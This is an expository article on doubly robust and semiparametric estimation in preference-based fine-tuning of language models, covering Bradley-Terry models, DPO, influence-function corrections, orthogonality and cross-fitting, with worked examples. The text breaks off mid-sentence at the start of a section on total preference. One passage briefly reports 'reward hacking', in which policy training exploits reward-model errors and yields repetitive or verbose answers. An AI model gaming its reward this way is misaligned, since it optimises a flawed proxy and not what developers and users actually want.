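# Semiparametric and doubly robust estimation in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

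## What is being estimated when a language model learns from preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers apply it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. They use comparisons because people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one or score its quality. The method relies on statistical models of how people choose and, in many versions, of how the responses were produced. Either kind of model can be wrong, and semiparametric statistics, which estimates one quantity of interest while leaving much of the rest of the problem unrestricted, offers corrections for such errors. The best known are doubly robust estimators, which converge to the true value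 of the quantity if either of two auxiliary models is correct. Preference learning has several candidates for the quantity to estimate, and the true value depends on which is chosen.

The approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard pipeline that first learns a reward from comparisons and then trains the model on it, as well as newer methods that do both in one step. AI judges now supply many of the comparisons. In mathematics and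 coding, where software can check an answer, developers often use no preferences at all.

### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person chose GPT-4's answer. This observation consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a binary label $z$, which is 1 if the person chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. It doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was or why the person chose it.

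The most basic thing such data can reveal is the preference function

$$g(x, y, y') = P(\text{a judge chooses } y \text{ over } y' \text{ for prompt } x).$$

The only restriction on the preference probability $g$ is symmetry: $g(x,y',y) = 1 - g(x,y,y')$. This probability is an average over the judges who labeled the pairs. If an AI model labeled them, $g$ describes that model's choices, and it describes human choices only to the extent that the two agree.

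Most methods add much more structure. They suppose that every response has a latent reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$g(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If one response has reward 2 and the other reward 1, the judge picks the better one with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 2 raises that to 0.88. Rewards of 101 and 100 would give 0.73 again, so comparisons identify only differences in reward, and adding any function of the prompt to $r$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) credit the model to Ernst Zermelo, who rated tournament players' strength in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

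*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of sufficient conditions for the Bradley-Terry model to describe annotators' choices. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks the response that then looks better. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is another classical model, Thurstone's. The logistic link function between reward and choice is therefore an assumption about how annotators' errors are distributed, and developers mostly adopt it for convenience.

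Sun and colleagues also point out that reward learning has far fewer comparisons per item than chatbot ranking. A public leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, plenty to estimate one score per chatbot. In reward learning, judges typically see each response once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward therefore has to be a function of features of the text, which also lets it score responses no judge has seen. In the simplest version, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and fitting $\eta$ is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In practice, developers usually train the whole network.

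### Two routes to a policy

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The two-stage route first fits a reward model $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, that is, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. It then looks for the policy that maximises

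$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ controls how strongly departures from it are penalised. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy slightly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that separating reward modelling from policy optimisation lets developers train the reward model with standard supervised methods and test it on its own. However, this approach takes a lot of computation because it requires sampling new responses throughout policy training.

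Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the second stage with a change of variables. For a fixed prompt and any reward $r$, a little algebra turns the penalised objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

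$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the policy itself as the unknown, yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

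DPO is thus still a Bradley-Terry regression, with a log ratio of policies in place of the reward model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and judges choose one response over another 73% of the time. To match that, the policy must multiply the odds between the two responses by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference. Over 500 tokens, a shift of about 2% per token is enough to do this.

The loss constrains only probability ratios. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a policy can satisfy it by raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. A policy can therefore predict preferences well and still generate poor responses.

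### Behaviour policy and reference policy

The behaviour policy, $\mu$, is the source of the responses in the dataset. In the original DPO recipe, it is the same as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The supervised model generates both responses, judges label them, and the same model then serves as the reference during training. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) therefore write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for both. Wills and colleagues use separate symbols, as does *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a general objective that compares the policy's responses with those of an opponent. The survey *Preference Tuning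 with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the opponent as $\mu$, while the survey by Liu and colleagues writes it as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The developer chooses the reference policy and has access to the model, so they can compute its probabilities exactly instead of estimating them, though it may be a poor model to regularise towards. The behaviour policy, which generated the responses in the data, is often unknown because public datasets mix responses from many models and people.

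In current practice, the models that generate the preference pairs differ widely from the reference policy. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes DPO runs on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs with the initial model as the reference. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model, trained by DPO on one of the Olmo datasets. It explains that the chosen response in each pair is a reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one is a trace from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Neither model is the reference policy, and the labels were assigned by which model wrote each response, without a judge comparing the two.

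*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ given the prompt, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, with reward $\log\, p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)$. To the extent that the Qwen pairs fit that description, the latent reward is how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. That reward may be useful to train on, but it isn't anyone's preference.

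When the behaviour policy $\mu$ is unavailable, developers sometimes estimate it from the collected responses. Rafailov and colleagues suggest fitting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the policy that generated the data. This estimates the distribution of winners, which is already skewed towards what judges prefer. Xu and colleagues fit to both responses in each pair, which is the right sample if the aim is to recover $\mu$. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of automated replies to customer reviews, also treats a model fine-tuned on the collected responses as an estimate of the behaviour policy. It also notes that if those responses are mediocre, penalising the new policy for departing from them limits how much it can improve.

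### The possible targets

Several quantities could be the target of estimation when a language model learns from preferences. Estimating the target can require other models, which statisticians call nuisance models or first-stage models.

| Target | Definition | Models needed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | $r(x,y)$, up to a function of the prompt | a link function |
| Value of a policy | average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts and the policy's responses | a reward model; the behaviour policy too, if the estimator reweights old data |
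| Total preference | probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over prompts | the preference function, the behaviour policy, or both |
| Best policy | the maximiser of value or total preference, usually minus a KL penalty | whatever the chosen objective needs |

How much a model must learn about the reward function depends on how the reward will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best response. This is true when the reward is used to choose the best of several sampled responses, but not when it is used in the KL-penalised objective, whose solution contains $e^{r/\beta}$ and so changes when the reward is rescaled.

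Total preference can be defined without a reward, and it has a natural scale on which one half means parity. Xu and colleagues observe that under the Bradley-Terry model the policy with the highest total preference also has the highest expected reward. This is true when the search covers all policies, because both criteria then select a policy that always gives the highest-reward response. The criteria can disagree when the set of policies is limited. Suppose the reference policy and policy A always produce responses with reward 0, while policy B produces a response with reward 10 in 30% of cases and reward −1 in the rest. B's expected reward is 2.3 against A's 0, yet B wins only about 49% of comparisons with the reference, and A wins half. Better estimation cannot settle which policy a developer should want, because that depends on whether the developer cares more about rare excellent answers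 or about how often users are satisfied.

The target also depends on the choice of opponent. When $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differ, Calandriello and colleagues define the target as preference over $\mu$, so a good score means beating whatever produced the dataset, which could be a much weaker opponent than the model the developer started from.

### Where each route can be misspecified

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. According to Xu and colleagues, this can happen with the preference model, the reward model and the reference policy. They say that PPO-based and DPO-based methods are both vulnerable to errors in the preference model, while PPO-based methods are also vulnerable to errors in the reward model and DPO-based methods to errors in the reference policy.

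Both routes share the strong Bradley-Terry assumption. Ten responses to a prompt have 45 pairwise choice probabilities, which the model has to produce from nine free reward differences. Cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, are the familiar violation, but Wills and colleagues show that much milder patterns also violate the assumption, because the log-odds of choice must sum to zero around every triangle of responses. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, the ranking is still consistent, but no reward function can reproduce all three probabilities. A bigger network doesn't help, because the error comes from using reward differences to model the choices. Even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices of annotators with different preferences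 generally don't.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when true preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, fitting one returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference function, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. Two teams with identical judges and unlimited data could therefore learn different rewards just because they sampled pairs at different rates.

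Errors in the reward model hurt PPO because it trains the language model towards responses with high predicted reward, including those that the reward model overrates. Many of these will be unlike any response in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms of this "reward hacking", such as repetitive or overly verbose answers, and conclude that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough to rule it out.

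DPO has no separate reward model, but it still seems vulnerable to this kind of misspecification, although Xu and colleagues count it as safe. Gopalan and colleagues point out that in DPO the policy class is the reward model, so the only rewards it can represent are log ratios that some setting of the network's weights can produce. Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform starting policy, and a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. The preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns that the first is good and raises its probability, which lowers the probability of the second, the best response. With $\beta = 10$, the expected reward drops from 1 under the starting policy to about 0.97. The drop is small, but it happens even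 with unlimited clean data. A real network has billions of parameters, but it also has vastly more possible responses than parameters.

The reference policy is the least clear item on the list. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy class is unrestricted, DPO recovers $\pi_r$ for any reference the developer supplies, whichever policy generated the responses, provided they cover what the new policy may produce. Changing the reference then changes the target, but the estimate of that target remains sound. Misspecification in the strict sense arises when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is used in place of the behaviour policy. An estimator that reweights old comparisons divides by the behaviour policy's probability of each response, so a wrong probability biases the answer directly. An estimator that predicts judges' choices avoids the division but is affected by any error in its preference model.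 Influence functions, which measure how each observation changes an estimate, provide a way to combine the two approaches.

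## How does an influence-function correction remove bias?

The correction is easiest to follow when people score single responses, so that the data hold numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Suppose a developer has records of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ from the behaviour policy $\mu$, and a reward $R$. The developer wants to know the value of a new policy $\pi$ without deploying it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big], \qquad r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x,y].$$

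In a simple example, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reward is 1 if the user accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Users accept A 50% of the time and B 90%, so the true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. The behaviour policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the target policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. The target policy's true value is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

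### The plug-in estimate

The obvious method is to fit a reward model $\hat r$ and use it in place of $r$ in the formula, which gives what statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Suppose the reward model's value for A is correct at 0.5, but its value for B is too low at 0.6. The plug-in estimate is then $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. The behaviour policy already earns 0.58, so the developer would conclude that the new policy brings no improvement, when it actually raises acceptance by 24 percentage points.

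The estimate is off by −0.24, which is the reward model's error on B (−0.3) times the probability that the target policy produces B (0.8). The reward model's error passes through at first order, meaning that halving it would also halve the error in the estimated value.

Flexible models nearly always have such errors. Newey, Quintas-Martinez and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Neural Nets for Generalized Linear Regression*, explain that machine-learning methods introduce some bias to reduce variance. This gives good predictions, but confidence intervals built on them tend to exclude the true value too often. The problem is worst for rare responses, because a penalised model with few examples of B will pull its prediction for B towards what it has learned from A. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, note that the reward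 model is fitted without knowledge of the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly on responses that the target policy seldom produces.

Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, shows that the bias of the plug-in estimate is the average of the model's own bias, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove it. The random error of an average over $n$ records shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the bias of a flexible model usually shrinks more slowly. As data accumulate, the bias outgrows the random error, and a confidence interval that reflects only random error narrows around the wrong value. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns about these intervals.

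### The influence function

To correct the bias, the developer needs to know how the value responds to small changes in the data. Write the target as $\psi(P)$, a function of the distribution $P$ of the records. Now mix in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of extra records that are all identical to one record $o$. The influence function is the rate at which the target moves:

$$\varphi(o;P) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\psi\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_o\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0},$$

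where $\delta_o$ is the distribution that puts all its probability on $o$. The influence function averages to zero over $P$, since adding more of the same mixture changes nothing.

Kennedy's shortcut for finding the influence function is to treat the data as discrete and apply the ordinary rules of differentiation. If $p(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, the policy's value is $\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The developer chooses $\pi$, so extra records can change only $r$ and $p$.

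- Extra records $(x,y,R)$ pull the average reward for that prompt and response towards $R$, at the rate $\{R - r(x,y)\}/\{p(x)\mu(y\mid x)\}$. The rarer the combination, the further each new record moves its average. In the formula for the value, this average has the coefficient $p(x)\pi(y\mid x)$. Multiplying the two leaves $\{R-r(x,y)\}\,\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$.
- Extra records also make prompt $x$ more common. This moves the value by the difference between the policy's average reward on that prompt and its average reward overall.

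Adding the two effects gives

$$\varphi = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\big\{R - r(x,y)\big\} + \sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,r(x,y') - V.$$

The importance weight $\pi/\mu$ follows directly from the calculation. In the example it is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for A and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for B. A user who rejects B therefore has an influence of $4 \times (0 - 0.9) = -3.6$, while a user who rejects A has an influence of only −0.125. The estimate of the target policy's value depends heavily on a few records of B, which the behaviour policy seldom produced.

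### The one-step estimator

For a smooth target, the error of the plug-in estimate has an expansion much like a Taylor series. If $\hat P$ is the fitted distribution, then

$$\psi(\hat P) - \psi(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\varphi(o;\hat P)\big] + \text{remainder},$$

where the remainder contains only squares and products of errors. The first term on the right is the first-order bias. It is an average over the true distribution, and the developer has a sample from that distribution, so the sample average of $\varphi(o;\hat P)$ estimates the bias with its sign reversed. Adding this average to the plug-in estimate gives the one-step estimator. *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions* (2026) compares it to a first-order Taylor correction, and Kennedy to one step of Newton's method.

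For the value of a policy, the one-step estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y) + \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\big\{R_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big\}\Big].$$

The first part is the plug-in estimate. The second part reweights the reward model's errors on the recorded responses by how often the target policy would produce those responses.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 records that match the true proportions, with 800 of A and 200 of B. Users accepted 400 of the As, as the reward model predicts, so these records contribute nothing to the correction. They accepted 180 of the Bs, a rate of 0.9 against the predicted 0.6. The Bs therefore have an average residual of 0.3. Each has a weight of 4, and together they make up a fifth of the data. The correction is $0.2 \times 4 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, which restores the estimate to 0.82.

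Large weights can push a one-step estimate outside the possible range, for example above 1 when every reward is 0 or 1. Kennedy describes an alternative, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which adjusts the fitted model until the average influence function is about zero and then computes the estimate from the adjusted model. This estimate stays within the possible range, and in large samples it behaves like the one-step estimator.

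### Why the bias is a product of two errors

The correction worked because the weights were right. Now suppose the developer doesn't know the behaviour policy and estimates its probabilities as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the weights become 1/3 and 2. Averaging the weighted rewards without a reward model gives $0.8 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \approx 0.49$. The one-step estimator gives $0.58 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$.

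| Estimator | Correct behaviour policy (0.8/0.2) | Wrong behaviour policy (0.6/0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone (0.5/0.6) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Weighting alone | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| One-step, wrong reward model (0.5/0.6) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| One-step, correct reward model (0.5/0.9) | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The one-step estimator is right whenever either model is right, so it is doubly robust. A short calculation shows why. Let $\Delta = \hat r - r$ be the reward model's error and let $\varrho = \mu/\hat\mu$ be the ratio of the true behaviour probability to the estimated one. The plug-in part has an error of $\Delta$, averaged over prompts and the target policy's responses. The correction removes $\varrho\Delta$, averaged in the same way. What remains is

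$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta\big].$$

In the example, $\varrho$ for B is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, so the bias is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.12$. The bias is zero if the reward model is right, because then $\Delta = 0$, or if the behaviour policy is right, because then $\varrho = 1$. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove this formula in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* for policies that choose at random, as language models do. The formula is exact at any sample size if the developer fitted both models on other data. They also point out that both simpler methods are special cases. Setting $\hat r$ to zero leaves only the weighting, and setting $\hat\mu$ to infinity removes the correction.

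The product does not guarantee an improvement when both models are wrong. If $\hat\mu$ is less than half the true probability of a response, $1-\varrho$ is larger than 1 in size, and the correction overshoots by more than the original error on that response. Correct importance weights average 1 over the data, which provides a simple check. Here the wrong weights average only $0.8 \times \tfrac13 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.67$, which indicates a problem. Dividing the weights by that average would improve the estimate from weighting alone from 0.49 to 0.74 and the doubly robust estimate from 0.70 to 0.76, though neither would reach the true value.

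Dudík and his co-authors credit the estimator's form to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed it for incomplete data in 1994, a year after Bickel, Klaassen, Ritov and Wellner set out the general theory in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation for Semiparametric Models*. In 2011, Dudík and his colleagues introduced it to policy learning, where it suited problems such as choosing advertisements, because a website can record whether a user clicked on the advertisement it showed but not whether the user would have clicked on another.

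"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" reports experiments on nine classification datasets, each with only 4 to 26 labels. The correct labels were hidden, and the only feedback was whether a randomly chosen label was right. The reward model alone was badly biased because it was linear and the true relationship was not. Weighting alone and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but adding the reward model made the doubly robust estimates vary less. The experiments don't test protection against a wrong behaviour policy, because labels were chosen uniformly at random and every behaviour probability was therefore known exactly.

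### Neyman orthogonality

The product formula has a more general counterpart that applies well beyond policy values. Many estimators solve an equation of the form $\mathbb{E}[m(W;\theta,\eta)] = 0$, where $W$ is a record, $\theta$ is the target and $\eta$ stands for all the nuisance models. The function $m$ is called a moment function or score. It is Neyman orthogonal if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m\big(W;\theta_0,\,\eta_0+\lambda(\eta-\eta_0)\big)\big]\Big|_{\lambda=0} = 0 \quad\text{for every candidate } \eta,$$

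where $\theta_0$ and $\eta_0$ are the true values. In words, start from the true nuisance models and move a small distance $\lambda$ towards any wrong ones. The average of the moment function must stay flat at first. The name honours Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959 for hypothesis tests.

We can apply this test to all three estimators of a policy's value by replacing the true reward function $r$ with $r + \lambda h$ and the true weight $w = \pi/\mu$ with $w + \lambda k$, where $h$ and $k$ are arbitrary errors.

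- For the reward model alone, the average shifts by $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$, which is proportional to $\lambda$.
- For weighting alone, it shifts by $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[k\,r]$, also proportional to $\lambda$.
- For the doubly robust estimator, the terms in $\lambda$ cancel and leave $-\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[k\,h]$, whose derivative at zero is zero.

Only the doubly robust moment function passes this test. Its advantage grows as the models improve. If both errors in the example are halved, the reward model gives B 0.75 and the weight on B is 3 instead of 4. The plug-in error then falls by half, from −0.24 to −0.12, while the doubly robust error falls to a quarter of its size, from −0.12 to −0.03. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, conclude that researchers shouldn't use weighting alone with generic machine-learning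 estimates of the propensity.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, made orthogonality a standard tool for use with machine learning. In one simulation, they estimated the effect of a treatment on an outcome that also depended on other variables through an unknown function, which they learned with a random forest. The function should have been easy to learn because it was smooth and involved few variables, but subtracting the forest's prediction from the outcome still gave a badly biased estimate of the effect. They then used a second forest to predict the treatment from the other variables, and based the estimate on the part of the treatment that this forest could not predict. This made the moment function orthogonal, and the estimates centred on the true effect. Foster and Syrgkanis extended the approach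 in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) to targets that are whole functions, which matters for reward learning because its target is a reward function.

### Cross-fitting

Orthogonality addresses the bias that regularisation introduces into the models. A separate bias arises when the same records are used both to fit the models and to compute the correction. In an extreme case, a reward model large enough to memorise its training data can reproduce every recorded reward. Its residuals on those records are then all zero, so the correction is also zero, and the developer is left with the plug-in estimate and no indication that the correction failed.

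Milder overfitting also causes bias. Chernozhukov et al. construct a model whose predictions are shifted slightly towards each recorded outcome, by an amount that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a sample of size $N$. The model is excellent by the usual standards, but if the researcher reuses the training data to compute the estimate, the model's errors correlate with the noise in the outcomes, and the resulting bias grows relative to the random error as the sample gets larger. Training the model on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another removes this bias.

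A single split would waste half the data, so cross-fitting rotates the parts. With 10,000 records and five folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the records at random into five folds of 2,000.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the reward model and the behaviour policy on the other 8,000 records.
3. Use these models to compute the doubly robust terms for the 2,000 records in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other folds, and average all 10,000 terms.

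Dividing the standard deviation of the terms by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ gives a standard error. The estimate depends somewhat on how the data are randomly divided, so Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, suggest repeating the procedure with new divisions and reporting the mean or median. They used 100 repetitions in their examples, which takes little compute for small models. With a large reward model, even one pass over five folds requires five training runs. A developer who already has a reward model trained on separate data can skip the rotation for that model.

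The folds must also be independent of each other. Ahrens and colleagues handle related records by treating everything about one individual as a single observation. The equivalent for preference data is to keep all responses to the same prompt in one fold. A comparison between two responses counts as one record, so it needs no special splitting scheme. For targets that pair separate records, which do need one, *Debiased Machine Learning U-Statistics* (Escanciano and Terschuur, 2026) splits the pairs instead of the records.

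Cross-fitting allows the models to be almost arbitrarily complex, but they must still be accurate. For the bias to be negligible next to the random error, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a common benchmark. At 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so two models with errors of around 0.1 leave a bias about as large as the random error. A smaller error in one model can compensate for a larger error in the other. Kennedy shows that the benchmark is hard to meet with many inputs. For a function of 50 variables with about five bounded derivatives, the best possible rate is $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Language models may do better on text, which has structure they can exploit, but this has to be tested empirically.

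### Orthogonality, double robustness and efficiency

Orthogonality and double robustness are distinct properties of the doubly robust estimator of a policy's value, though writers often treat them as one. Orthogonality means that small errors in the nuisance models have no first-order effect. Double robustness allows one model to be wrong by any amount, as long as the other is right. Double robustness implies orthogonality, at least for smooth moment functions whose two models can vary independently. If the average of the moment function stays at zero however much one model changes, its derivative with respect to that model must also be zero.

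Double robustness guarantees that the estimate converges to the truth, but not how fast. If the reward model stays wrong and the developer estimates the behaviour policy flexibly, the error in the value usually shrinks only as fast as the error in the estimated behaviour policy, so the standard confidence intervals are too narrow. *On doubly robust inference for double machine learning* (Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney, 2021) gives a way to fit the models, for one class of regressions, that keeps confidence intervals valid when one model is wrong. Even then, the estimator may not be regular, meaning that tiny changes in the true distribution can alter its behaviour in large samples. This difficulty disappears if the developer recorded the behaviour probabilities when generating the data, because the weights are then exact and the standard error is valid even with a poor reward model.

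The influence function used to correct bias also determines the limit on an estimator's precision. For a model with finitely many parameters, the Cramér-Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator. To extend the bound to an unrestricted model, statisticians consider one-parameter families of distributions that pass through the true one. Estimation can't get easier when more distributions are possible, so the bound for any such family also applies to the unrestricted model. The largest of these bounds, called the semiparametric efficiency bound, is the variance of the influence function divided by $n$.

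In the example, with 1,000 records, the bound corresponds to a standard error of 0.017. The doubly robust estimator reaches it when both models are correct. If the weights are correct but the reward model is wrong (0.5/0.6), the estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.023. Weighting alone is also unbiased with correct weights, but its standard error is 0.047, so it would need more than seven times as much data to match the bound. An estimator can therefore lose efficiency and still be protected against bias. Similarly, Chernozhukov and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that all efficient moment functions are orthogonal, but not the reverse, and that an inefficient orthogonal one is sometimes worth using because it is more robust.

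Orthogonality can hold without double robustness, for example when the target depends nonlinearly on a single nuisance model. One such target is the probability that two independent draws from the behaviour policy are the same response, which is the expected share of pairs that would be useless for comparison. Its true value is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. With the wrong behaviour policy (0.6/0.4), the plug-in estimate is 0.52 and the one-step estimate is 0.60. The remaining error, −0.08, is minus the sum of the squared errors in the two probabilities (0.04 each). It shrinks fast as the model improves, as orthogonality requires. But if the model stays wrong, no second model can bring the error to zero.

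Reward learning from comparisons has a similar problem because of the link function. Suppose the target is the reward gap between two responses, and judges choose the better one with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. The true gap is 2, but the reward model gives 1. An orthogonal correction takes the difference between the observed and predicted choice frequencies, $0.88 - 0.73$, and divides it by the slope of the logistic curve to convert it into reward units. Even with the correct slope at the true gap, the corrected estimate is 2.43. The curve bends between 1 and 2, so a straight-line conversion overshoots, and the remaining error depends on the square of the reward model's error. This is why Newey and colleagues also require the regression itself to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in nonlinear cases, however good the other nuisance model is. Total preference avoids this requirement because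 it is an average of choice probabilities, which a developer can estimate directly without converting them into rewards.

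## How does doubly robust preference optimization work?

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), which Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, estimates and maximises total preference, the probability that a response from the target policy is preferred to one from the reference policy. Its estimator scores a candidate policy using existing comparisons, and its training procedure looks for the policy with the highest score after subtracting a KL penalty.

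DRPO takes its target from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, whose general objective averages $\Psi(g(x,y,y'))$ over responses from the policy and the opponent, then subtracts a KL penalty. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. Liu and colleagues explain that if $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the one PPO and DPO aim for. DRPO instead uses the preference probabilities without transforming them, which avoids the curvature error that comes with estimating reward gaps.

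### Three estimators of total preference

Xu and colleagues assume that a single policy generated both responses in every pair, independently of each other, and that this policy is also the opponent. With $\mu$ for that policy, total preference is

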